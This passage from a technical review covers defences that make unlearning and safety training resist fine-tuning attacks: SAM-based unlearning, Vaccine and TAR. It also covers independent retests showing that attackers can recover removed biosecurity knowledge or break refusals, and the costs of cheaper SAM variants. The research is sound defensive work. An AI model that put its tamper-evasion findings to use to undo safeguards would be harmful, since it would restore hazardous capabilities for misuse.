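The forget loss $L_f$ is high when the model still knows the passages it should forget. The retain loss $L_r$ is the usual training loss on text the model should still handle well. An attacker starts from the resulting weights and looks for the shift $v$ that minimises a relearning loss, $L_{\text{relearn}}(w+v)$. Fan and colleagues assume that this loss is the exact negative of the forget loss. Then

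$$\min_v L_{\text{relearn}}(w+v)=\min_v\big[-L_f(w+v)\big]=-\max_v L_f(w+v),$$

so the attacker's best shift is the one that raises the forget loss most. With a limit on its length, the defender's problem becomes

$$\min_w\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L_f(w+v)+\lambda L_r(w)\Big].$$

At each update, the defender takes an ascent step on the forget loss and computes the forget gradient at the shifted weights. The defender also computes the retain gradient at the unshifted weights and updates the model using the sum of the two gradients.

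The assumption holds exactly for gradient difference (GradDiff), one of the unlearning methods they tested, because its forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. The ascent step therefore points in the same direction as the first gradient step of someone relearning the same passages.

It holds less well for their main method, negative preference optimisation (NPO). If $r$ is the probability that the current model gives to a passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, NPO's loss for that passage and its gradient are

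$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^\beta\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla\log r,$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed setting. The fraction in front shrinks as the model forgets. Suppose $r^\beta$ is 1 for one passage and 0.01 for another. The ascent step gives the first about fifty times the weight of the second, whereas an attacker who trains on both in the ordinary way weights them equally. SAM's adversary therefore concentrates on the passages that the model remembers best, and the attacker may make more progress on the others.

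If the search found the true maximum of the forget loss within the radius, no attack that stayed within that radius could raise the forget loss above it, even if the attacker optimised a different loss. A single ascent step does not guarantee this, because it tests only one direction. The forget loss may also be a poor measure of what the attacker gains, since a model can assign a low probability to every removed passage and still answer four-option multiple-choice questions correctly.

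### The link to a gradient penalty

As in data poisoning, a straight-line estimate turns the search of the ball into a penalty on steep slopes. If $g$ is the gradient of the forget loss, the defender approximately minimises

$$L_f(w)+\rho\|g\|.$$

To minimise this sum directly, the defender would need the gradient of $\|g\|$, which is $Hg/\|g\|$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the forget loss. The full gradient would be

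$$g+\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|}.$$

As shown earlier, this is approximately SAM's gradient at the shifted model, so SAM applies the penalty without ever computing $H$.

Fan and colleagues conclude that training with this penalty drives the curvature along the gradient towards zero, but this does not follow from the formula alone. Where the penalised loss stops falling, the two terms of its gradient must cancel, which they can do while both are large.

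NPO's gradient shrinks as the model forgets, so the penalty can become small even where the ordinary prediction loss is still steep. A map of the prediction loss on the forgotten text partly addresses this concern, showing a sharp change around the model unlearned with NPO alone and a much smoother surface around the one unlearned with SAM. But the map covers only two random directions, which may not include the one an attacker would take.

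### Relearning biosecurity knowledge

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta and the biosecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests expert knowledge close to hazardous topics rather than the hazardous knowledge itself. Fan and colleagues compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss. Random smoothing averages the loss over random weight shifts, and weight averaging combines models from several points in the unlearning run. The gradient penalty explicitly adds $\rho\|g\|$ to the loss, and the curvature penalty penalises changes in the gradient over a short step.

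These are the percentages of WMDP questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over five relearning trials. Lower is better for the defender, and guessing gives 25%. The last column shows the percentage correct on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before relearning.

| Unlearning method | Before relearning | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
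| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 | 42 |
| NPO with random smoothing | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 | 41 |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 48 | 43 |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 57 | 45 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 | 46 |

SAM had the best or joint best result in every relearning test, but it lowered the MMLU score by two points. Its protection also faded quickly. After one pass over 60 samples, the SAM model had regained 29 points, compared with 37 for the model without SAM. An attacker with a few dozen more passages can undo most of the defence.

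Random smoothing did as well as SAM when the attacker used 40 samples, but much worse when the attacker made three passes over 20. This suggests that the uphill direction matters, which the data-poisoning experiments could not show. However, Fan and colleagues did not match the lengths of the random and uphill shifts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of direction.

SAM also helped with two other unlearning methods:

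| Unlearning method | Before relearning, without / with SAM | 20 samples | 60 samples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 27 / 28 | 55 / 35 | 64 / 56 | 43 / 46 |
| RMU | 34 / 34 | 61 / 58 | 64 / 60 | 57 / 57 |

RMU scrambles the model's internal signals for the unwanted text. It kept far more general knowledge than the other methods but gained least from SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. When they let SAM's adversary shift seven layers instead of three, relearning became harder. The small gain may also be due to RMU's forget loss, which is the least similar to an attacker's because it does not measure prediction.

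The attacker doesn't need the removed text to restore the knowledge. Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 60 samples of news articles, school mathematics problems or film reviews, and the SAM model kept lower WMDP accuracy than the NPO model in each case. The forget loss was not the negative of the attacker's loss in these tests, so SAM's benefit does not depend on the two losses being exact opposites.

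### Relearning books and news

MUSE, a second benchmark, tests whether a model has forgotten BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. It has separate scores for word-for-word repetition and knowledge of the content. The models were LLaMA-2 7B for the news and ICLM 7B for the books.

| Model | News, repetition | News, knowledge | Books, repetition | Books, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 99.6 | 58.3 |
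| NPO, before / after relearning | 0.0 / 56.6 | 43.9 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 67.5 | 0.0 / 45.3 |
| NPO with SAM, before / after relearning | 0.0 / 51.5 | 42.3 / 54.7 | 0.0 / 58.4 | 0.0 / 38.3 |

SAM reduced every score after relearning, but only by 3 to 9 points. On the news articles, the SAM model repeated nothing before relearning but reached almost 90% of the original score afterwards. Fan and colleagues give the number of relearning samples as 75 to 125 in the text but 200 to 600 beside the chart, so the strength of these attacks is uncertain.

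Most of the loss of useful knowledge came from unlearning itself. On text from the books that the model should have kept, the knowledge score fell from 67.0 to 34.7 with NPO and to 35.5 with SAM.

The radius was 0.01. At 0.001, SAM hardly helped on the books, and the repetition score after relearning was even higher than without it. At 0.1, repetition after relearning fell to 53.0, but the model became less useful, with its score on retained text dropping to 23.9. It still scored zero on both forgetting measures before relearning, which does not fit Fan and colleagues' explanation that a large radius prevents the model from forgetting effectively.

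### Adversarial prompts

An attacker can also search for a prompt that brings out the removed knowledge, without changing the weights. Fan and colleagues automatically searched for adversarial text to place before each WMDP question. The NPO model became clearly worse at withholding answers, while the models with SAM or random smoothing showed no loss of protection.

They traced the difference to the first few words of an answer, where the NPO model's predictions remained close to the original model's. An adversarial prompt that produced the start of an answer could therefore lead to the rest. With smoothing, the predictions differed from the original model's from the first word onwards. This is a useful by-product, since the SAM objective does not involve prompts. However, the result covers only one kind of prompt attack, and the defence may fail against a prompt search that takes it into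 account.

### Vaccine shifts the signals between layers

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), an earlier defence, uses SAM's step against a different threat. A company that offers fine-tuning can keep the weights private, but customers upload their own training examples, and a few harmful ones can undo the safety training. *Vaccine* found that as the share of harmful examples grew, the hidden embeddings of safe question-and-answer pairs, which are the signals each layer passes to the next, drifted further from their original values.

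Vaccine therefore lets the adversary shift the signals during safety training. If $e_l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $f_l$ the function that the layer computes, the problem is

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;L(w,\epsilon),\qquad e_l=f_l(e_{l-1})+\epsilon_l,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the safe examples and $\epsilon$ combines the shifts in all layers. The ascent step is

$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}L}{\|(\nabla_{e_1}L,\dots,\nabla_{e_k}L)\|},$$

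with $k$ layers in total. The inner problem still searches a ball, but one in the space of signals instead of weights. The two radii have different units. If the input to a layer has length 50, a weight change of length 0.1 can shift the output by up to 5, so a large drift in the signals can come from a small move in weight space. A shift in the signals also need not match any single change of the weights across all inputs, as the earlier comparison of input and weight attacks showed.

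Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine in 2024 on models with 2.7 to 7 billion weights. The harmful score is the percentage of unsafe replies to 500 harmful requests. For Llama-2-7B, after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of film-review classification mixed with harmful examples, the scores were:

| Share of harmful examples | None | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
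| Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

The gain is largest when 5% of the examples are harmful and shrinks to 3.4 points at 20%. Even without harmful examples, the Vaccine model gave unsafe replies to 42% of the requests, so the method slowed the loss of safety training that was already rather weak. Accuracy on the customer's own task fell by up to 1.8 points, except at the highest share of harmful examples, where it rose slightly.

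Random shifts were a poor substitute for gradient-based ones. One random setting lowered the harmful score only to 56.0 and cut accuracy on the customer's task to 73.8%, while a gradient-based shift lowered the score to 49.0 with 93.6% accuracy. A follow-up, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), examines whether shifting only some of the layers is enough.

### TAR simulates the attacker's training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, replace the ball with actual training runs. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. At each update it samples several simulated attackers, each of which fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. The defender then solves

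$$\min_w\;\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_A\big[L_{TR}(A(w))\big]+\lambda_2L_r(w),$$

where $A(w)$ is the model that attacker $A$ produces and $L_{TR}$ is a loss that is low when the attack has failed.

The search has no radius limit, so the simulated attacker can go as far as 64 steps take it. But the objective averages over the sampled attackers instead of taking the worst one, and attackers who train in a way the sample does not cover may succeed.

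TAR uses the same approximation as SAM, but with a short training run in place of the ascent step. Differentiating through 64 training steps would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attacker's total change to the weights as fixed. It computes a gradient at the attacked model and applies it to the original weights, just as SAM does with the gradient from its shifted model.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the defender needed a different loss from the attacker's, not the same loss with its sign reversed. When they reversed the sign, the defender learned to make the attacker's loss explode during the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the attacker soon recovered and the loss stayed low for the rest of the run. They therefore rewarded the defender for high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions widely over possible next words. This eventually hindered the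 attacker at every simulated step. Any defence that considers only the beginning of the attacker's path, as a small ball does, could fail in the same way as the reversed loss.

They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two restricted fields. These are the percentages of correct answers, with RMU for comparison. "Other subjects" refers to MMLU questions outside the restricted field.

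| Removed subject | Original model | TAR, before / after attacks | RMU, before / after attacks | Other subjects, original / TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 / 35.2 | 31.2 / 64.9 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 / 27.1 | 27.5 / 46.0 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 / 28.6 | 29.5 / 42.2 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

The figures after the attacks are averages, but an attacker needs only one successful attempt. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that resistance varied when the attacker trained a small set of extra weights or used unfamiliar learning rates. TAR also did much less to preserve refusals than to keep knowledge out. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary safety training.

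### Independent tests of durability

Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues, including researchers from Princeton and Google, repeated the attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) examined TAR's published biosecurity model and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal signals for harmful text towards random noise.

They first ran each of the original attacks five times with different random seeds. For each of three attacks on TAR, the best run raised WMDP accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. Both sets of results can be correct, because accuracy varied so much between runs. RepNoise had the same weakness. At two of the three learning rates, its worst run produced a model about as harmful as one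 produced by attacking the undefended model.

Small changes to the attackers' training made their attacks succeed more reliably. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's model produces extremely large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which can destabilise the attacker's run. A run that stays stable through this phase recovers the knowledge. TAR thus seems to make the loss around the model's weights steep and uneven, whereas SAM tries to make it flat. Neither method necessarily removes the knowledge from the weights. For TAR, fine-tuning on text from the retain set also recovered much of the accuracy.

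Removed knowledge could be recovered from an earlier version of TAR's published model without further training. The model's accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the questions in its usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies. The second version fixed this problem but often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

The broader costs were also larger than the original evaluation had suggested:

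| Test, in per cent | Original model | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The last row shows that removing one kind of dangerous knowledge made the model more likely to answer other harmful requests. Tamirisa and colleagues have since revised their paper to cite this retest, and they now claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps. The claim Qi and colleagues tested was resistance to up to 5,000 steps.

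Newer work adds to these doubts. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of TAR and of SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, tracks safety throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after it, because an attacker can stop at whichever step gives the most useful model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, since someone who runs a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or internal signals without training it.

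These tests did not include SAM-based unlearning. Its results come from the researchers who developed it, and the attacks on it were fairly short. This leaves the question open, because the retest of TAR showed that repeating an attack a few times and reporting the best run can change the conclusion.

### How far does fine-tuning travel?

The most serious objection to the ball is its size. At a radius of 0.01, if the ascent step spread its shift evenly over seven billion weights, each would move by about 0.00000012. If further training moved a typical weight by 0.00001, the distance would be

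$$0.00001\times\sqrt{7{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx0.84,$$

or 84 times the radius.

Even the defender's own training probably leaves the ball immediately. Fan and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0000025 to 0.00001 for unlearning. Adam and its relatives, the optimisers most people use for language models, begin by moving each weight by roughly the learning rate. If Fan and colleagues used one of these, a single early update could move the weights a distance of 21 to 84 times the ball's radius.

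A low loss inside the ball is weak evidence of a low loss that far out. On a quadratic landscape, the rise due to curvature grows with the square of the distance. If curvature adds 0.001 to the forget loss at the edge of the ball, it adds about 7 at 84 times that distance. The real loss may not follow this curve, and the search puts no bound on the difference.

A defender can reply that the length of the path is not all that matters, because much of an attacker's movement may be in directions that do not restore the knowledge. The experiments also show that SAM slows relearning, so if relearning does leave the ball, SAM's effect must extend beyond it. This is the smoothing explanation from data poisoning. It fits the gradual loss of protection as the attacker uses more samples, because a longer run can leave the flattened region.

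Measuring the distance between the unlearned and relearned weights would settle part of the argument, but Fan and colleagues do not report it. Huang and colleagues measured drift only in the signals between layers, not in the weights. In an experiment with Vaccine, the ordinarily trained model's drift began to rise sharply after about 1,000 fine-tuning steps, and its loss on safe examples rose at around the same time. This supports the idea that drift in the signals matters.

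A useful experiment would be to save the weights throughout relearning, record their distance from the starting weights, and compare the forget loss at each point with the loss after an ascent step of the same length. If the loss during relearning were higher at every distance, the ascent step would be missing the dangerous direction. If it were lower, the main problem would be the radius.

### Training the bad model instead

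A developer can learn what an attacker could achieve by attacking its own model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that developers of open-weight models were comprehensively testing them with the safeguards removed. The next month, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which it trained the kind of model an attacker might produce instead of approximating one.

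The model that such a training run produces is certainly one that further training can reach. The developer doesn't have to choose a radius or assume that the attacker's loss is the negative of the defender's. The developer can also test this model on realistic tasks, which wouldn't be useful with the temporary model that an ascent step produces.

The result is only a lower bound on the risk, because a better-funded attacker, or one with better data, might produce a more dangerous model. New training methods can also appear after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. Actual fine-tuning takes far too long to repeat at every training update, so it is suited to deciding whether to release a model, while SAM, Vaccine and TAR try to change the model before that decision.

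| Approach | What the adversary changes | What limits the adversary | How the search works |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-based unlearning | Weights | Distance from the current weights | One ascent step |
| Vaccine | Signals between layers | Combined length of the shifts | One ascent step |
| TAR | Weights | 64 training steps | Several simulated attacks |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Weights | The tester's data, skill and computing budget | Full training runs |

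### Unlearning false descriptions of pictures

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends the SAM approach to models that describe images. These models sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination, which the paper treats as an unlearning problem. An existing method, EFUF, trains a model against its own false descriptions while preserving accurate ones. The paper's method, SARE, adds an ascent step that shifts the weights to make the false descriptions more likely, then trains the model to avoid them even at the shifted weights.

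SARE's forget loss, like GradDiff's, is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so SARE's adversary takes the same kind of step as someone training the model to relearn the false descriptions.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on two models with seven billion weights. The figures are the percentages of captions that mention at least one absent object:

| Model and method | Before relearning | 60 samples | 140 samples | Ordinary fine-tuning |
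|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, EFUF | 41.8 | 45.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA, SARE | 34.4 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | 43.6 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl, SARE | 37.3 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

Without unlearning, the rates were 49.4% for LLaVA and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl. Relearning on 140 samples brought LLaVA with EFUF almost back to its original rate but hardly affected LLaVA with SARE. On mPLUG-Owl, the rate with SARE also rose, though about half as much as with EFUF. "Ordinary fine-tuning" used about 10,000 samples from the original training data, so the last column is relevant to developers who update a model without wanting to restore its errors.

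The method works only within a narrow range of radii. In the tuning experiments on LLaVA, the rate was 44.0% at a radius of 0.01, 29.1% at 0.05, 29.5% at 0.10 and 50.2% at 0.15. The benefit had disappeared at 0.15, and at 0.10 the model became much worse at recognising which objects were present. The main results give 34.4% for what appear to be the same settings as the 29.1%, and Fang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

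The SARE researchers did not measure sharpness, because they thought it would take too much computation for models of this size. Instead, they treated resistance to relearning as a sign of a flat loss, so their experiments cannot be used as evidence that flatness causes the resistance. SARE also changed only the layers that connect the image system to the language model, and a search over all the weights might give different results.

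### What model sizes do the results cover?

The main experiments with SAM-based unlearning, SARE, Vaccine and TAR used models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights. The three models in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* range from 1 to 9 billion.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that the largest language models have trillions of weights, and its author knows of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with size. Each fine-tuning step costs more on a larger model, but nobody knows whether a larger model would need more or fewer steps to recover what a defence removed. The post estimates that 10,000 steps would cost about $200 for one of the smaller models.

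## What does the search cost, and what do cheaper versions give up?

Most of the work in training a neural network goes into computing gradients, so the number of gradients per update gives a good first estimate of a method's cost:

| Training method | Gradients per update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| SAM | 2 |
| SAM with $k$ ascent steps | $k+1$ |
| Adversarial training with ten steps on the inputs | 11 |
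| The same with one weight perturbation (AWP) | 12 |
| Defence that simulates $T$ steps of fine-tuning | at least $T$ more than without the simulation |

The extra gradient for a weight perturbation takes about the same time in every method, so the relative increase depends on how many gradients each update already needs. Ordinary training needs one, so the extra gradient doubles the training time. Adversarial training with $s$ attack steps on the inputs needs $s+1$, so the increase is $1/(s+1)$, which is 50% for one step and 9% for ten. Ordinary unlearning needs two, one on the text to forget and one on the text to keep, so adding SAM takes about 50% more time.

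In the experiments in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the extra training time was about 8%. This is close to 9% partly by luck, because gradients for the pixels and the weights don't take exactly the same amount of work, and training also includes other work, such as loading images. A longer search soon requires much more computation. Taking ten steps on the weights instead of one brings the total to 21 gradients. Alternating twice between images and weights takes 23, and three times takes 34. As described earlier, none of these longer searches made the networks much more robust.

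TAR simulates each attacker with 64 steps of fine-tuning, which takes at least 64 extra gradients per attacker. At the other extreme, XSAM's loss measurements add only a few per cent to the computation SAM needs.

### Memory

SAM shifts the weights and then restores them, so it has to store either the original weights or the shift. For a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, this takes 14 GB. Training with Adam already requires storing the weights, their gradient and two running averages, which take 56 GB if every number uses two bytes. SAM raises this to 70 GB, not counting the layer outputs stored to compute the gradient.

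Two bytes per weight may also be too few to represent the shifted model. In the unlearning experiments described earlier, an evenly spread shift would move each weight by only about 0.00000012. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. A shifted weight of that size would round back to its original value, so much of the search would test the original model again. Four-byte weights largely avoid the problem, but the copy then takes 28 GB.

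### Perturbing only some layers

A method that perturbs fewer weights saves memory only if it also avoids computing gradients for the rest. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* that earlier methods still computed these gradients. ESAM perturbs a random subset of the weights but computes a full gradient for the update. Another method computes the full gradient first and then discards most of it.

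Cheng and colleagues' own method, SL-SAM, picks a random set of layers for each update, and perturbs and updates only those layers. Layers with large recent gradients are more likely to be picked, but every layer keeps some chance, because a layer that matters little now may matter later. On average, SL-SAM computed gradients for 47% of the weights of a vision model, 22% of a medium-sized language model and 21% of a large one. They report scores comparable to those of the best competing methods, and the highest score in the test on the large language model.

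Training time fell by at most 25.8% compared with SAM, much less than the share of frozen weights might suggest. One likely reason is that every input still has to pass through all the layers. Gradients also have to pass back through frozen layers to reach active ones nearer the input.

Freezing layers narrows the search. SL-SAM shifts each active layer by the full radius, so a linear estimate of the rise in loss is the radius times the sum of the active layers' gradient lengths. If three layers have gradients of length 12, 4 and 3, and the radius is 0.1, the estimated rise is 1.9 from shifting all three layers, 1.2 from shifting only the first, and 0.3 from shifting only the last. SL-SAM shifts every layer at some point over many updates, but no single search finds a bad model that requires changes in all the layers at once. That matters against an attacker who can fine-tune every layer,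 as in the unlearning experiments with RMU.

### Perturbing low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, and $B$ and $A$ have rank 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. If all seven billion of the model's weights were in matrices like this, storing a shift of the adapters would take about 55 MB instead of 14 GB.

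Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-LoRA*, show which models a search over the adapters can reach. Shifting $B$ by $\epsilon_B$ and $A$ by $\epsilon_A$ changes the full matrix by

$$B\epsilon_A+\epsilon_BA+\epsilon_B\epsilon_A.$$

The last term was more than 10,000 times smaller than the others in their measurements, so the shift depends almost entirely on the current $B$ and $A$. For example, in a two-by-two matrix with $B=(1,0)^\top$ and $A=(1,0)$, the first two terms can change every entry except the bottom-right one. If the loss rises fastest when that entry changes, the search misses the worst-case direction. $B$ and $A$ also settle quickly during training, so the search then keeps covering nearly the same directions.

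One test used T5-base, a small language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Of the methods compared, applying SAM to the adapters gave the flattest loss when only the adapter weights were perturbed. Perturbing all the weights still raised the loss sharply, though less than after ordinary LoRA. The result for all the weights matters more for a released model, because the adapter becomes part of the full weights.

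Bi-LoRA adds a second adapter for the adversary:

$$W=W_0+B_1A_1+B_2A_2.$$

Bi-LoRA updates both adapters using a single gradient computation. The first adapter takes a step downhill and the second takes a step uphill. The method then shrinks the second adapter if it exceeds the radius, and discards it at the end of training. This makes Bi-LoRA similar to the two-timescale methods described earlier. Liu and colleagues tested it on language models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights and report better generalisation than with ordinary LoRA.

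The second adapter can search outside the directions of the first, but it still has a low rank. Let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ be the singular values of one layer's gradient. On a straight-line estimate, the best shift of rank $r$ achieves this share of the rise available to an unrestricted shift of the same length:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}.$$

If 100 singular values are equal, a shift of rank 8 achieves 28%. If the values are 10 and 1, a shift of rank 1 achieves over 99%. (Liu and colleagues use the plain sum of the largest singular values in their theory, which would fit a limit on the spectral norm but not the limit they actually set.)

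### Using SAM on only some updates

If a share $\zeta$ of the updates use SAM and the rest are ordinary, training needs $1+\zeta$ gradients per update on average. Peak memory is the same as when every update uses SAM, since each SAM update still needs the same amount.

The simplest version, SS-SAM, uses SAM on randomly chosen updates. LookSAM uses it at regular intervals, typically every fifth update. It splits SAM's gradient into a part along the ordinary gradient and a part perpendicular to it, then reuses the perpendicular part until the next SAM update.

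Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Policy to Employ Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proposed AE-SAM, which uses SAM when the batch gradient $g$ is unusually large:

$$\|g\|^2\ge\mu+c\,\sigma.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of $\|g\|^2$. The threshold $c$ falls from 1 to −1 during training, so if $\|g\|^2$ is normally distributed, as it roughly was in their experiments, the share of SAM updates rises from about 16% to 84%. The schedule relies on earlier evidence that SAM helps most near the end of training. Using SAM only for the last tenth of the updates would take just 10% more computation than ordinary training.

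In 2023, Jiang and colleagues compared these methods on an 18-layer residual network. The last column shows results after they replaced 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Where a cell has two gradient counts, the first is for the clean data and the second for the noisy data.

| Method | Gradients per update | CIFAR-100, accuracy in % | CIFAR-10 with 80% noisy labels, accuracy in % |
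|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 78.2 | 28.2 |
| SAM | 2 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| SS-SAM | 1.5 | 80.1 | 47.3 |
| AE-SAM | 1.5 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| LookSAM | 1.2 / 1.5 | 79.9 | 69.7 |
| AE-SAM combined with LookSAM | 1.2 / 1.5 | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| ESAM | 2, with savings in each | 80.4 | 15.0 |

On clean data, every method that used less computation than SAM came within 0.3 points of it or did slightly better, but with noisy labels these methods differed by more than 60 points. LookSAM reached 69.7% when it used SAM on every second update but only 51.8% on every fifth. ESAM did worse than ordinary training. It saves computation partly by updating on only some of the examples, chosen by how sensitive their loss is to the weight shift, and with so many false labels this may favour the wrong examples. The combination of AE-SAM and LookSAM almost matched SAM, so computation can be cut by a quarter without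 losing SAM's resistance to noisy labels, at least on this network and a similar one.

AE-SAM's rule can miss a sharp minimum, because the full gradient is zero at an exact minimum however steeply the loss curves around it. Gradients from small batches don't vanish there, and Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that the variance of these gradients tracks generalisation. This makes the rule reasonable for improving accuracy, but a small gradient doesn't rule out a bad model nearby.

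### Replacing the ascent gradient

A method can also avoid computing a gradient by finding the uphill direction from information it already has, most obviously the gradient from the previous shifted model. Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024), in *SAMPa*, tried this on three networks on CIFAR-10, and it was less accurate than ordinary training on all three. On one network it reached 93.99%, compared with 94.20% for ordinary training and 94.26% for SAM.

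*EMASAM* (2026) uses the running average $\bar w$ of the weights during training. The shift points away from this average:

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{w-\bar w}{\|w-\bar w\|}.$$

Each update needs only one gradient, and the paper reports the best test accuracy among the methods it compares. However, the formula doesn't reliably find models with high loss, because it can shift the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model has one weight with loss $\tfrac12w^2$, and training has steadily lowered the weight from 1.2 to 1.0, with an average of 1.1. Shifting the weight another 0.1 away from the average gives 0.9, which reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. If the weight instead bounces between 0.1 and −0.1, with an average near zero, the same rule raises the loss. The method may therefore work best in narrow valleys where training overshoots, which could explain why it helps accuracy.

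### Computing both gradients at once

SAM cannot compute its two gradients at the same time, because it needs the first to locate the shifted model. SAMPa gets around this with a second sequence of models, $y_t$, that predicts where the weights will go:

$$\hat v_t=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(y_t)}{\|\nabla L(y_t)\|},\qquad y_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla L(y_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla L(w_t+\hat v_t).$$

The prediction $y_{t+1}$ uses only a gradient from the previous round. One processor can therefore compute the gradient at the shifted model while another computes the gradient at $y_{t+1}$ for the next ascent step. The second processor uses the next batch, so that each ascent step and the update that follows it use the same examples. When SAM used different batches for the two gradients, it did worse than ordinary training on all three networks tested.

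For a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 18.81 seconds with SAM on one graphics processor and 10.94 seconds with SAMPa on two. SAMPa was therefore 1.7 times as fast, but it used 16% more processor time in total. It used 2,016 MiB of memory on each processor, compared with 2,290 MiB for SAM. The network has fewer than a million weights, so a copy of them takes less than 4 MB, and these figures are a poor guide to memory use in large language models.

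The full version of SAMPa also mixes the gradient at $y_{t+1}$ into the update, with a weight of 0.2, and doubles the radius. The average accuracies over five networks were, in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary, twice as many epochs | SAM | SAMPa without mixing | SAMPa with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.52 | 95.81 | 95.86 | 95.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.92 | 78.90 | 78.91 | 79.22 |

Without mixing, SAMPa matches SAM almost exactly, as a faithful copy should. The full version's further gain must come from the mixing or the larger radius. On ImageNet, the full version reached 77.44% accuracy and SAM reached 77.25%.

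Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model BERT on nine tasks. The average score was 74.6 with AdamW, 76.6 with SAM and 78.0 with SAMPa at a mixing weight of 0.1. Most of the improvement came from a single two-choice task, where the scores were 26.4%, 41.2% and 51.6%, so even the best was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These experiments measured the search direction itself, which most work on faster variants does not do. The cosine similarity between SAMPa's ascent gradient and the one SAM would have used stayed above 0.99 throughout training on the 56-layer network. By a linear estimate, a SAMPa step therefore raises the loss by at least 99% as much as a SAM step of the same length. SAMPa also misses what SAM misses, such as the sides of the steep valley described earlier.

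### A separate perturbation for each example

Some researchers have instead strengthened the adversary by giving each example in a batch of $N$ its own weight shift. This takes $2N$ gradient computations on single examples rather than two on the whole batch.

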